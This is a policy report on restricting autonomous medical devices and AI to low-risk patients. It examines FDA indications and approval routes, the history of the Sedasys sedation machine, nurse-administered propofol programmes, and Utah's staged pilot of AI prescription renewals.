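# Restricting autonomous medical AI to low-risk patients, and what earlier devices teach

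## What it means to approve a machine for some patients only

A regulator approves a medical product for a stated condition and group of patients, and often for a stated setting. Together, these are the product's *indication*, and a company can ask for a wide or narrow one. An *indication-limited approval* is deliberately narrow. For example, it may allow a machine to be sold only for use on healthy adults, even though the machine would run just as well on anyone.

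A narrow indication can be the first stage in approving a machine that acts without a doctor. The regulator lets the machine work alone on patients whom a mistake is unlikely to harm badly, then extends the permission to harder cases if the results are good enough. This is *staged autonomy*, the removal of human review in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. Two American examples are Sedasys, a sedation machine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013 and its maker withdrew in 2016, and Utah's AI prescribing programme, which began in 2026.

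### What an indication can limit

In the United States, the company drafts the indication. *De Novo Classification* (2021), the federal rule for new kinds of device in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant to describe the disease or condition the device is for and the patients it is meant to serve, and to state whether it needs a prescription. The FDA then judges whether the evidence supports that use. A company that asks for a narrow group therefore needs evidence about that group only, and the FDA cannot make it apply for a wider one.

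An indication is more specific than an *intended use*, which is the device's general purpose. The FDA uses scalpels as an example in *The 510(k) Program* (2014). Many scalpels have no indication beyond cutting tissue, so their indication and intended use are the same. A scalpel sold for removing one type of cancerous cell has a more specific indication.

The FDA's *Indications for Use* form for EyeArt, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy), is a single page. It limits use to healthcare providers, and only for detecting retinopathy that is more than mild or that threatens sight. The patients must be adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the photographs must come from certain camera models. A clinic that ran EyeArt on a teenager would be outside the indication, as would one that ran it on an adult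 with known retinopathy, although such a patient is more likely to need treatment.

An approval can also limit where a device is used and how it is supervised. A monitor approved for hospital wards is not automatically approved for the home, and the approval of Sedasys required an anaesthesia professional to be within reach.

### Software that advises and software that acts

For the purposes of staged autonomy, a system is *autonomous* if its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. If the output has no effect until a clinician reviews it, the software is giving advice.

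The most widely used American vocabulary for this comes from billing codes. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the CPT codes that US doctors use to report their services to insurers, and an appendix to the codes classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Only one code for AI existed when the scheme reached the AMA's panel in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, and it tightened the definitions in May 2026. The current wording is in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, but the examples below come from the previous edition, *Appendix S* (2025).

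*Assistive* software supplies relevant data without drawing conclusions from it. For example, an algorithm might check an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart is working poorly. A doctor must then interpret the finding and write the report.

*Augmentative* software produces a measurement that was not in the input. One such program uses a scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart, which doctors otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery. The estimate can influence treatment, but the doctor interprets it.

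*Autonomous* software interprets the data itself and reaches a clinical conclusion. EyeArt does this with retinal images, as does IDx-DR, a similar product that the FDA allowed onto the market in 2018. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retina and upload the images. The software then recommends either referral to an eye professional or another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). No eye specialist looks at the photographs. The second result carries most of the risk, because a patient whose disease the software has missed may not be checked again for a year.

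The AMA's autonomous category is wider than the definition given above and has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician must accept or reject, which is still advice under the stricter definition. At Level II, the software gives warning of an action and leaves a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, it starts the action itself and continues until a clinician steps in. Actions at Levels II and III can take effect without anyone having looked at the case, and this report counts both levels as autonomous.

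Regulators use the word "autonomous" even more loosely. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by FDA official Heather Agler (2026), applies it to devices that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". Her examples range from insulin pumps that adjust their own dose to imaging systems that only help someone spot an abnormality. A buyer or regulator therefore can't learn much from the label, and has to find out who sees the output and whether that person can stop it in time.

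The difference between advice and action also matters legally. US law exempts some advisory software from FDA oversight. According to Agler, exempt software must not process medical images or physiological signals, must display or analyse medical information, must give its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently check the basis for them. A system that acts before a professional has checked its output cannot qualify.

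### Three American routes to market, and the European rule

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, many AI devices are in Class II, and devices that sustain life or carry serious risk are in Class III. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a *predicate* exists, meaning an older device that the new one can be compared to.

**Premarket approval** is the most demanding route and applies to Class III devices. The company must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, normally including clinical studies that report adverse reactions, device failures and patient complaints. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes Class III devices as those that support life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness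 or injury. Sedasys took this route, and other autonomous machines may have to do so even if their manual versions did not. Agler warned developers that adding autonomy to a Class II device can change its classification, so that it needs premarket approval.

**De Novo classification** is for a device that has no predicate but whose risk is low or moderate. The company must show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks and propose controls that would keep the device reasonably safe. For a Class II device, these include *special controls*, such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after the device goes on sale. IDx-DR came to market this way. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new regulation for the whole device type, and the new device can serve as a predicate for later ones, according to the agency's *De Novo Classification Request*. The first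 company therefore helps set the terms for its competitors. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and the company may not sell it.

**510(k) clearance** is the route for a device that has a predicate. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, which means as safe and effective, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The intended use must be the same, but the technology may differ if it doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. *FDA Oversight*, an issue brief from the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), describes this as the most common and fastest route and says it often requires no clinical trial. It reports that more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices had FDA authorisation by July 2025, about 300 more than eleven months earlier.

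A strategy of gradual widening depends heavily on how far an indication can change before the FDA treats it as a new intended use. Two blood tests in the FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) show where the agency has drawn the line. One test detected a stomach bacterium in patients with ulcers, and its maker wanted to name children with ulcers specifically. The FDA agreed that this was equivalent, since doctors already knew a lot about the test at different ages. The other test measured a clotting factor in people with a suspected rare deficiency, and its maker wanted to sell it for predicting strokes in adults without symptoms. Although the laboratory procedure was the same, the FDA refused because positive results could now send large numbers of apparently well people for invasive investigation, and there was little published evidence. The FDA's later guidance lists changes that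 need particular attention, including moves from adults to children, from hospital to home, and from diagnosing sick people to screening well ones. Outright refusals on this ground are uncommon, and new intended uses accounted for about a tenth of the cases in which the agency found a device not equivalent.

**The European Union** has no single agency that approves devices. For all but the lowest-risk products, independent certifiers designated by national governments, called notified bodies, assess the device and the manufacturer's evidence. The European counterpart of the indication is the *intended purpose*, the use that the manufacturer specifies in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. It can restrict a device in almost the same way. The European statement for IDx-DR, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, limits the product to healthcare providers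 testing adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, much as the American form does for EyeArt. The maker also instructs clinics to always refer the patient if the software cannot produce a result.

### Off-label use and label creep

A product can reach patients outside its original group in two ways, which need different remedies. Suppose the FDA approves a program for adults aged 40 to 60 with healthy kidneys, and the program adjusts the dose of their blood-pressure tablets by itself.

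If a doctor with no free appointments enrols a 78-year-old patient whose kidneys are failing, this is *off-label use*, the use of an approved product outside its indication. The doctor makes that decision, and the indication does not change.

Suppose every doctor uses the program only as approved. The maker runs a small study in people just over 60 and obtains an indication up to 70. It then uses that decision and another small study to obtain an indication for all adults. A third application adds patients with mild kidney disease. After six years the program is adjusting doses for 78-year-olds with mild kidney disease, entirely within its indication, and nobody has followed a reasonable number of such patients for even a year. This is *label creep*, in which the official indication widens step by step, faster than the evidence for the new uses grows.

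Off-label use can lead to label creep, the gradual widening of a product's approved uses. The FDA observed in 1998 that once a use becomes routine, doctors and manufacturers want it on the label for reasons of liability and reimbursement. The label may then be widened because the use is common, without enough evidence to support it. But a label may also be widened to include a use that good studies already support, and staged autonomy is meant to allow this kind of widening.

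### Five assumptions behind starting with low-risk patients

Starting with low-risk patients is attractive because mistakes should do less damage, and the experience gained should help the regulator judge what comes next. For that to work, five things have to be true.

1. **The low-risk group can be identified beforehand.** The boundary has to rest on facts that someone can establish before the machine acts, such as age, diagnosis or the name of a drug. Those facts must also predict who will come to serious harm. A patient whose danger becomes apparent only halfway through a procedure has already passed the test for entry.

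2. **Use stays inside the group.** A doctor under pressure may stretch the boundary, and so may a patient who answers a questionnaire carelessly. The machine then treats people on whom nobody has tested it.

3. **Use in the group yields evidence that bears on the next one.** There is an awkwardness here from the start. Regulators choose these patients because serious harm is rare among them, so even a long period of use may produce few serious events from which to learn. Healthy patients may also reveal little about how the machine would cope with frail ones.

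4. **The limit moves only when that evidence warrants it.** This calls for a *release criterion*, a result fixed in advance that allows the regulator to lift a restriction. It will often call for a *post-approval study* too, which is one that the regulator requires after the product is on sale. A limit can move too early, under commercial pressure, or stay in place long after good results have come in. Software changes that the FDA has agreed to in advance offer no way round the problem, since, as Sandalow and colleagues note, they must stay within the existing indication.

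5. **Clinicians and buyers accept the restricted product for long enough.** A machine for the easiest patients competes with staff who can treat everybody, and a hospital that buys the machine must usually go on paying the staff. If too few hospitals buy it, the evidence stops arriving.

If one assumption fails, the others can fail too. Results from low-risk patients lose much of their value if high-risk patients are mixed in with them, and no study can finish if the hospitals have returned the machine. The sections below check each assumption against the record of real products, beginning with Sedasys.

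## Sedasys, the sedation machine approved only for healthy adults

Sedasys gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel) and upper endoscopy (a camera examination of the gullet and stomach). Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson (J&J), made the machine. The FDA approved it in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or only mildly ill, and only where an anaesthesia professional was on site. The agency also ordered two studies whose results could have removed the need for that professional. Ethicon completed neither before J&J left the business in 2016.

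American doctors already had two usual ways of sedating these patients. A nurse could give midazolam, a sedative from the same family as Valium, with an opioid painkiller such as fentanyl. This was cheap, but it could leave the patient drowsy for much of the day. Or an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist could give propofol, which acts and wears off much faster. But propofol can stop a patient breathing, and no drug reverses its effect, so under its US label only people trained in general anaesthesia should give it.

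Anaesthesia specialists' fees for one procedure could reach $2,000, compared with $150 to $200 for each use of Sedasys, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). The commentary site KevinMD (2013) cited a *New York Times* estimate that payments to anaesthesiologists for colonoscopy sedation had quadrupled between 2003 and 2009. Ethicon designed Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse, who stayed with the patient throughout, could give propofol without an anaesthesia specialist.

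### How the machine gave the drug

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), a clinician first entered a starting dose rate of up to 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Sedasys calculated an opening dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. Staff had to wait three minutes between increases. If the patient was briefly uncomfortable, staff could press a button to give an extra dose, or *bolus*, at most once every 90 seconds.

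Monitors tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. To check that the patient was still responsive, the machine played a spoken request and vibrated a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine limited further increases in the dose. If deafness or arthritis prevented the patient from using the handset, a clinician judged responsiveness instead.

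Sedasys also controlled the oxygen supply and would not deliver propofol without it. It gave two litres a minute by default, eight if blood oxygen fell below 96%, and twelve at 88% or less.

A *yellow alarm* meant trouble was developing, such as blood oxygen down to 92%. The machine alerted the staff, paused the propofol, and restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered. A *red alarm* for low oxygen or a halt in breathing stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it. During red alarms for other problems, such as low blood pressure or a fast pulse, the machine kept giving propofol and the doctor had to decide what to do, because the propofol might not be the cause.

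Sedasys never raised the dose by itself. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) make this point in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, in response to descriptions of it as a fully automatic system. Sedasys could cut or stop the drug without anyone's approval, but a person had to request any increase, which had to stay within the machine's limits. The FDA called this "semi-autonomous control".

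Staff could also give a bolus during either kind of alarm. Lin and colleagues describe the alarms as blocking boluses, but the FDA stated that the machine only displayed a warning and that only the 90-second wait could prevent a bolus. In the main trial, staff gave at least one bolus in 77% of colonoscopies with Sedasys, and boluses supplied 27% of the propofol.

### What the trial found

Ethicon removed the anaesthesiologist from its studies in steps. In two preliminary studies, with 96 patients in the United States and Belgium, an anaesthesiologist operated the machine for the first half of the patients. A gastroenterologist's team operated it for the second half, with an anaesthesiologist still in the room. The results were good enough for the main trial to go ahead without an anaesthesiologist.

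That 2007 trial enrolled 1,000 patients at eight sites. The investigators randomly assigned them to Sedasys or to the standard combination of midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. Everyone knew which method the patient was receiving.

The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%, counting only falls that lasted more than 15 seconds. As a rough illustration, a patient who spent 30 seconds at 85% would score 150 (30 seconds times five percentage points). A lower score is better.

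| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, standard | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with a low-oxygen episode | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
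| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant in colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not in upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). The FDA relied mainly on the colonoscopy results, reasoning that longer sedation gives problems more time to appear.

Scores varied widely between sites, and two sites had far worse scores than the rest in both groups. At one of them, the colonoscopy averages were 84.9 with Sedasys and 378.5 with standard sedation. At another site, no colonoscopy patient in either group had a low-oxygen episode. The FDA repeated the analysis without the two worst sites, and Sedasys still did better in colonoscopy.

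Patients on Sedasys kept more oxygen in their blood, even though patients stopped breathing about equally often under both methods. The trial required at least two litres of oxygen a minute for everyone, but only Sedasys raised the flow automatically when blood oxygen dropped. That may explain the difference, in which case part of the benefit came from a feature that has little to do with dosing propofol.

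The worrying result was that some patients were sedated more deeply than intended. The target was *moderate sedation*, in which a patient still responds to speech or a light touch. Under *deep sedation*, a patient responds only to repeated or painful stimulation and may need help to breathe. Twelve of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) went deeper than intended at least once, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) in the other group, and some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. The numbers are small, and a simple chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain the difference. The episodes were temporary, and no Sedasys patient died or needed a hospital stay. But the machine was meant to let propofol be given by nurses who had not been trained to manage deeply sedated patients.

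The trial provided almost no evidence about sicker people. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) grades patients by their general health before a procedure. Class I patients are healthy, Class II patients have a mild illness such as well-controlled high blood pressure, and Class III patients have a severe one. The trial accepted all three classes, but only 28 Class III patients took part, and 18 of them received Sedasys.

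The investigators also excluded anyone with diagnosed sleep apnoea or a body mass index (BMI) of 35 or more, both of which can make it harder to keep a sedated patient's airway open. The final indication and its contraindications mentioned neither, and relied on the ASA class to describe the patient's health. A patient diagnosed with mild sleep apnoea might well be graded Class II, and the indication would then cover them even though the trial had excluded such patients.

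### Rejection, appeal and approval

An FDA advisory panel on anaesthesia devices considered the trial in May 2009 and voted 8–2 for approval with conditions. All ten members wanted one person in the room to have no task except watching the patient and the machine. Nine voted for formal training in propofol and airway management, and nine for a controlled launch with a further study. A proposal to exclude patients over 70 passed 6–4, and no one seconded a proposal to drop upper endoscopy. Panel members also had doubts about the trial, including its small number of sites, the lack of a uniform drug regimen in the comparison group, and the use of oxygen levels as a stand-in for harm.

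The FDA does not have to follow its panels, and in 2010 it rejected the machine. It objected mainly that the episodes of unintended deep sedation did not support letting a wider group of staff give propofol. Ethicon had proposed training to deal with this, but the agency noted that nobody had tested whether the training improved patient outcomes. Sedasys did gain approval in Europe and Canada that May.

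J&J appealed, though the FDA had granted such an appeal only once before, more than 20 years earlier, according to Becker's ASC Review's *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System*. Becker's *FDA Grants Official Approval for Appeal of Sedasys System* reported the agency's announcement that it would refer the case to an advisory committee. By February 2012, the FDA had written to Ethicon that the device was approvable. In April, J&J's finance chief told investors that questions remained about follow-up data, training and monitoring after launch, according to The Pink Sheet's *J&J's Sedasys Sedation System Now "Approvable," Though Some Questions Remain*.

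The FDA and Ethicon settled those questions by adding safeguards. An outside society of anaesthetic experts developed a course with online teaching and five simulated emergencies. The FDA had not received new proof that nurses could manage an over-sedated patient, so it required an anaesthesia professional on site. Ethicon accepted this and agreed to study whether it was necessary. The FDA and the company also replaced the panel's age limit with the ASA classes. The FDA approved the device on 3 May 2013, still relying mainly on the 2007 trial for clinical evidence.

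### The limits, and the results that could have lifted one

The FDA approved Sedasys only for minimal to moderate sedation of adults in ASA Classes I and II during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. The person managing the sedation had to be trained and could not help with the procedure. An anaesthesia professional had to be available on site to respond to an emergency, and the agency expected Ethicon to write this requirement into its contract with every hospital or clinic that used the machine. Patients treated outside the trial would therefore have more specialist cover than the trial patients did.

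The smaller of the two post-approval studies was to enrol 866 patients and record how trained staff responded to alarms. Staff had to assess the patient at once after a yellow alarm and give suitable treatment after a red one. A single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the on-site requirement in place.

The larger study was to follow 7,430 patients in routine practice and count rescues, cases in which the gastroenterologist's team could not manage an over-sedated patient's breathing and an anaesthesia professional had to step in physically. The aim was to show with 99% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients needed a rescue. The study would fail if the first rescue was due to poor training. If the first rescue had another cause, the study could continue, but a second rescue would end it.

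These strict criteria applied to only one restriction, the requirement to have an anaesthesia professional in the building. Meeting them could have lifted that requirement, but would not have allowed the machine to be used for Class III patients, longer operations or deep sedation. The approval set no criteria for allowing those uses, and Ethicon would have needed different evidence and a new FDA decision for any of them.

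### How far the studies got

The FDA approved two study protocols in October and November 2014, about a year and a half after it approved the machine, according to *P080009 S002* and *P080009 S003* in beudamed's online listing of device approvals. The alarm study enrolled 51 of its planned 866 patients, all at one location, before it was terminated, according to its registry entry, *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists the larger study as terminated too, but gives no enrolment figure.

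J&J introduced Sedasys slowly, and only four US hospitals were using it in May 2015, according to the Americus Times-Recorder.

That same month, Ethicon began a recall. Hospitals had been cleaning the control units with disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions, and the plastic had started to degrade. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, and closed it a year later, according to agency data in *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' database. The record lists Ohio, Rhode Island, Texas and Washington. The recall covered 14 units, according to RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System, SEDPRU01*. Ethicon handled it by writing to customers. There is no sign that the recall caused the withdrawal.

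### A year of routine use in Seattle

The best evidence on Sedasys in ordinary practice comes from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, which started with two machines in September 2014 and soon had seven. By December, the center was using them for almost all low-risk outpatient endoscopies. Lin and colleagues, who worked there, compared 2,677 colonoscopies from the first year with 2,286 that the same 17 doctors had performed with midazolam and fentanyl the year before.

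Patients left the recovery room after an average of 31 minutes, down from 45.6. Nurses recorded 83% of them as awake on arrival, compared with 49% before. The doctors completed as many examinations as before and found polyps about as often. The unit cut overtime in the recovery room by 32%, which saved more than $14,000 a month. Nurses were anxious about the machine at first but became its strongest supporters.

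Serious trouble was rare in the 2,677 colonoscopies. Twenty patients had a mild fall in blood oxygen, which staff corrected by lifting the chin and reducing or pausing the drug. Two had a larger fall and needed a mask for less than a minute to help them breathe. In one of those two cases, the doctor called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered without the anaesthesiologist's help. None of the colonoscopies involved a rescue by the standard of the larger FDA study.

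This is encouraging, but it couldn't replace the FDA's studies. The hospital had no complication figures for its earlier patients, so Lin and colleagues could not show that Sedasys was safer than what it replaced. Five of the authors had been consultants for the Sedasys business. The study covered only colonoscopy, and they found upper endoscopy with the machine more difficult.

Virginia Mason kept sicker patients away from Sedasys by treating them in a separate endoscopy unit. Even so, 1.4% of the colonoscopy patients, about 37 people, were in Class III, which made their treatment off-label. That was twice as many Class III patients as had received Sedasys in the trial. The doctors chose them because their illnesses, such as kidney or liver disease, did not affect the heart or lungs. The hospital also accepted patients with a BMI of up to 40, whereas the trial's limit was 35.

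In its first year, this one hospital used Sedasys on more than three times as many patients as the alarm study needed, so a lack of patients cannot fully explain why that study ended with 51. Such studies also need willing hospitals and patients' consent, and this one needed a real-time record of every alarm. A busy unit may have little reason to take on that work, particularly if it already has an anaesthesiologist in the building and would gain nothing if the requirement were removed.

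### The opposition

Anaesthesiologists lobbied against Sedasys for years. They argued that no machine could match their skill or cope with an emergency, and they also stood to lose a large source of income. When approval began to look likely, their professional society stopped opposing the machine outright and pressed for restrictive guidelines instead, the Americus Times-Recorder reported. The narrow indication helped J&J with these critics. Paul Bruggeman, who managed the Sedasys business, said it was "comforting to anesthesiologists".

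It did not reassure all of them, partly because nobody expected the indication to stay narrow. An administrator at ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, one of the four early users, said openly that he dreamed of using the machine beyond the endoscopy unit. He had also had to overcome his own staff's objections to introducing it. Nurse anaesthetists had similar worries. *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines*, an article from AORN, the association of operating-room nurses, quotes one as saying that "removing the human factor from anesthesia is not logical". Another thought Sedasys could be a helpful tool but preferred that a professional who had met and assessed the patient be in charge.

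### Why so few hospitals bought it

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys. Its spokesperson said the decision was part of a plan to focus on "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities", according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. J&J was restructuring its device business at the time and planned to cut about 3,000 jobs. Technical work on the machine had continued, since the FDA approved a set of software fixes that same month, according to beudamed's *P080009 S012*.

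The restructuring explains the timing of Sedasys's withdrawal better than it explains the product's failure. A company looking for products to drop would naturally choose one that had reached only a few hospitals in three years. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC Review, quotes an insider who said that sales had fallen short of expectations. The poor sales are harder to explain.

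**The narrow patient group** was probably not the main reason Sedasys failed. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, many of them routine screenings of healthy people. Virginia Mason had enough eligible patients to keep seven machines busy. Hospitals would have needed another way to sedate everyone else whether or not they bought Sedasys.

**The on-site requirement** probably did more damage, although it affected some buyers much more than others. Large hospitals already have anaesthesia staff in the building, which is how Virginia Mason met the requirement. An independent endoscopy clinic without such staff would have had to hire someone to stand by, and could then have asked that person to give the propofol. The requirement also discouraged some of the most likely customers from buying the machine, while the studies that might have removed the requirement depended on hospitals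 using it.

Professional opposition made things harder for Sedasys, but it is difficult to tell how much. The FDA's stated reasons for its 2010 rejection came from the trial data, and its own anaesthesia panel had voted in favour. Opponents may have had more influence inside hospitals, where anaesthesia departments can affect who is allowed to give which drugs. The experience in Toledo suggests this, but it also shows that a determined administrator could overcome the opposition.

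Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, favour the explanation that Sedasys failed because it was **a poor fit with the way doctors worked**. They give three reasons: it could lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing was too slow for quick examinations of the upper gut, and it could provide no more than moderate sedation. The opening dose took three minutes, while procedures in Ethicon's preliminary studies lasted less than seven minutes on average. In Toledo, the alarms sounded at small dips in oxygen, and nurses had to keep telling a sleepy patient to take deep breaths.

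The limit on sedation depth was perhaps more important. By 2015, more and more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation, which required an anaesthesia professional, according to HealthLeaders' *Anesthesia Meets Automation* (2015). Doctors in the trial much preferred Sedasys to midazolam, but the trial did not compare it with propofol given by an anaesthesiologist, the service the machine was supposed to replace.

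This may explain who bought the machine. Virginia Mason and the Toledo gastroenterologist interviewed by the Americus Times-Recorder had both been using midazolam and fentanyl, the gastroenterologist because his hospital was short of anaesthesiologists. For both, Sedasys meant better sedation and faster recovery. A clinic that already offered deep sedation would have been switching to a lighter kind. It might also have lost money, because the American payment system, as Lin and colleagues point out, gave endoscopy practices strong incentives to keep using anaesthesia professionals.

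Sedation depth, payment and the on-site requirement together explain the weak sales better than the restriction to healthy patients does. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on the views of users, reviewers and the company, none of whom surveyed the hospitals that decided not to buy. But it matters for the strategy of starting with low-risk patients, since it suggests that a product can have plenty of eligible patients and still fail for lack of buyers.

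### Nurses giving propofol without the machine

Virginia Mason stayed with propofol after it lost Sedasys, rather than going back to midazolam. In late 2016, it moved to a method in which a nurse and the endoscopist control a continuous propofol infusion through an ordinary programmable hospital pump, following the same dosing and safety rules that Sedasys had used. When Lin and colleagues wrote their paper, the team had treated more than 200 patients this way and described the experience as excellent, but had not yet published any results.

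The change counts against the view that the machine was essential. With an ordinary pump, a person has to notice when the patient's oxygen level falls and turn the drug down, which Sedasys did automatically. The hospital evidently believed that its nurses could do this after two years of practice with the machine. It also gave up a legal advantage. With Sedasys, staff without anaesthesia training could give propofol within an approved use, whereas the drug's own label still reserved it for people with that training.

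Hospitals in Queensland, Australia, independently reached a similar arrangement without Sedasys. Anaesthetists usually provide sedation for endoscopy there, but the state is short of staff. *The stepwise implementation of a safe and effective Endoscopist-Directed Nurse-Administered Propofol Sedation* (Godambe, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how two hospitals on the Sunshine Coast introduced nurse-given propofol between August 2023 and July 2024.

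The programme, like Sedasys, was limited to patients in ASA Classes I and II. But it also set an upper age limit of 75, required a BMI below 35, and excluded procedures likely to take a long time. The endoscopist gave the first doses of midazolam and propofol, and the nurse then added small amounts of propofol on the endoscopist's instructions.

The hospitals also reduced supervision of the nurses in stages. Each nurse completed 22 hours of workshops, including simulated emergencies, and attended a two-day course at Cairns Hospital, which had run such a programme for ten years. A preceptor then supervised each nurse through 30 colonoscopies, directly at first and more distantly later. The head of anaesthetics and a senior gastroenterologist then had to sign off each nurse, so the anaesthetists helped decide when the nurses no longer needed them. Some staff still complained that the anaesthetics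 team had too little part in designing the programme.

Godambe and colleagues compared 118 of these colonoscopies with 118 in which an anaesthetist gave the sedation. Patients in the nurse-led group spent a median of 18 minutes in recovery, compared with 24 in the anaesthetist group. No patient in the nurse-led group had a recorded complication or went to hospital within 72 hours, while one in the anaesthetist group did. Doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas at similar rates in both groups.

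The study is too small to detect rare harm, and the groups were not equally healthy. A third of the nurse-led group were in Class I, compared with a sixth of the others. A single endoscopist also treated everyone in the nurse-led group. Of the 15 staff who answered a survey, 60% thought the method was safe, but a fifth did not want to take part, and some of those did not want the responsibility without an anaesthetist present.

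Nurses at Cairns have given propofol in about 25,000 procedures, more than three times the number of patients in the larger study that the FDA ordered for Sedasys. Sedation-related complications occurred in 0.26% of the Cairns procedures. That rate can't be compared directly with the FDA's limit of one in 1,000, which applied only to physical rescues by an anaesthesia professional, because it covers complications of sedation in general. Cairns built up its record over years of routine work with trained nurses, while Sedasys was on the American market for less than three years.

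## Utah's programme of AI prescribing

In Utah, an AI system began renewing prescriptions under a 12-month agreement between state officials and its maker, Doctronic, whereas Sedasys reached patients only after a federal approval that took years. The Utah system questions patients who want a renewal, then decides whether to grant it. When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, but the agreement allows for removing that check in stages.

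Renewals account for about 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Officials hope quicker renewals will stop people running out of medicine while they wait for an appointment.

### How Utah suspends its own rules

The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign *regulatory mitigation agreements*. Each agreement suspends particular state rules for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at first. The regulator for the field must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this case, that was the Division of Professional Licensing.

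The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the title, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which state law reserves for licensed people. It also agreed not to discipline the doctor named on a renewal, provided that the doctor served only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

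Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when the doctor may never see the case. The office says this keeps a person accountable, and in its FAQ it describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". That description is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the Division promises not to enforce several of those standards against them.

### What the system checks before a renewal

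The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches the patient's. It also queries Surescripts, a network that records the prescriptions pharmacies fill. If the network lists a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

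The system then interviews the patient, asking what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

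Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or remotely. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

Much of the medical information comes from the patient. Pharmacy records can show that someone collected their blood-pressure tablets, but not that their kidneys have since begun to fail.

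### The permitted drugs

The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number as 191, and the state has since referred to about 190. These are probably counts of the same list at different dates, because the office has removed two entries, a headache tablet containing butalbital (a barbiturate) and flecainide (a drug for irregular heart rhythms).

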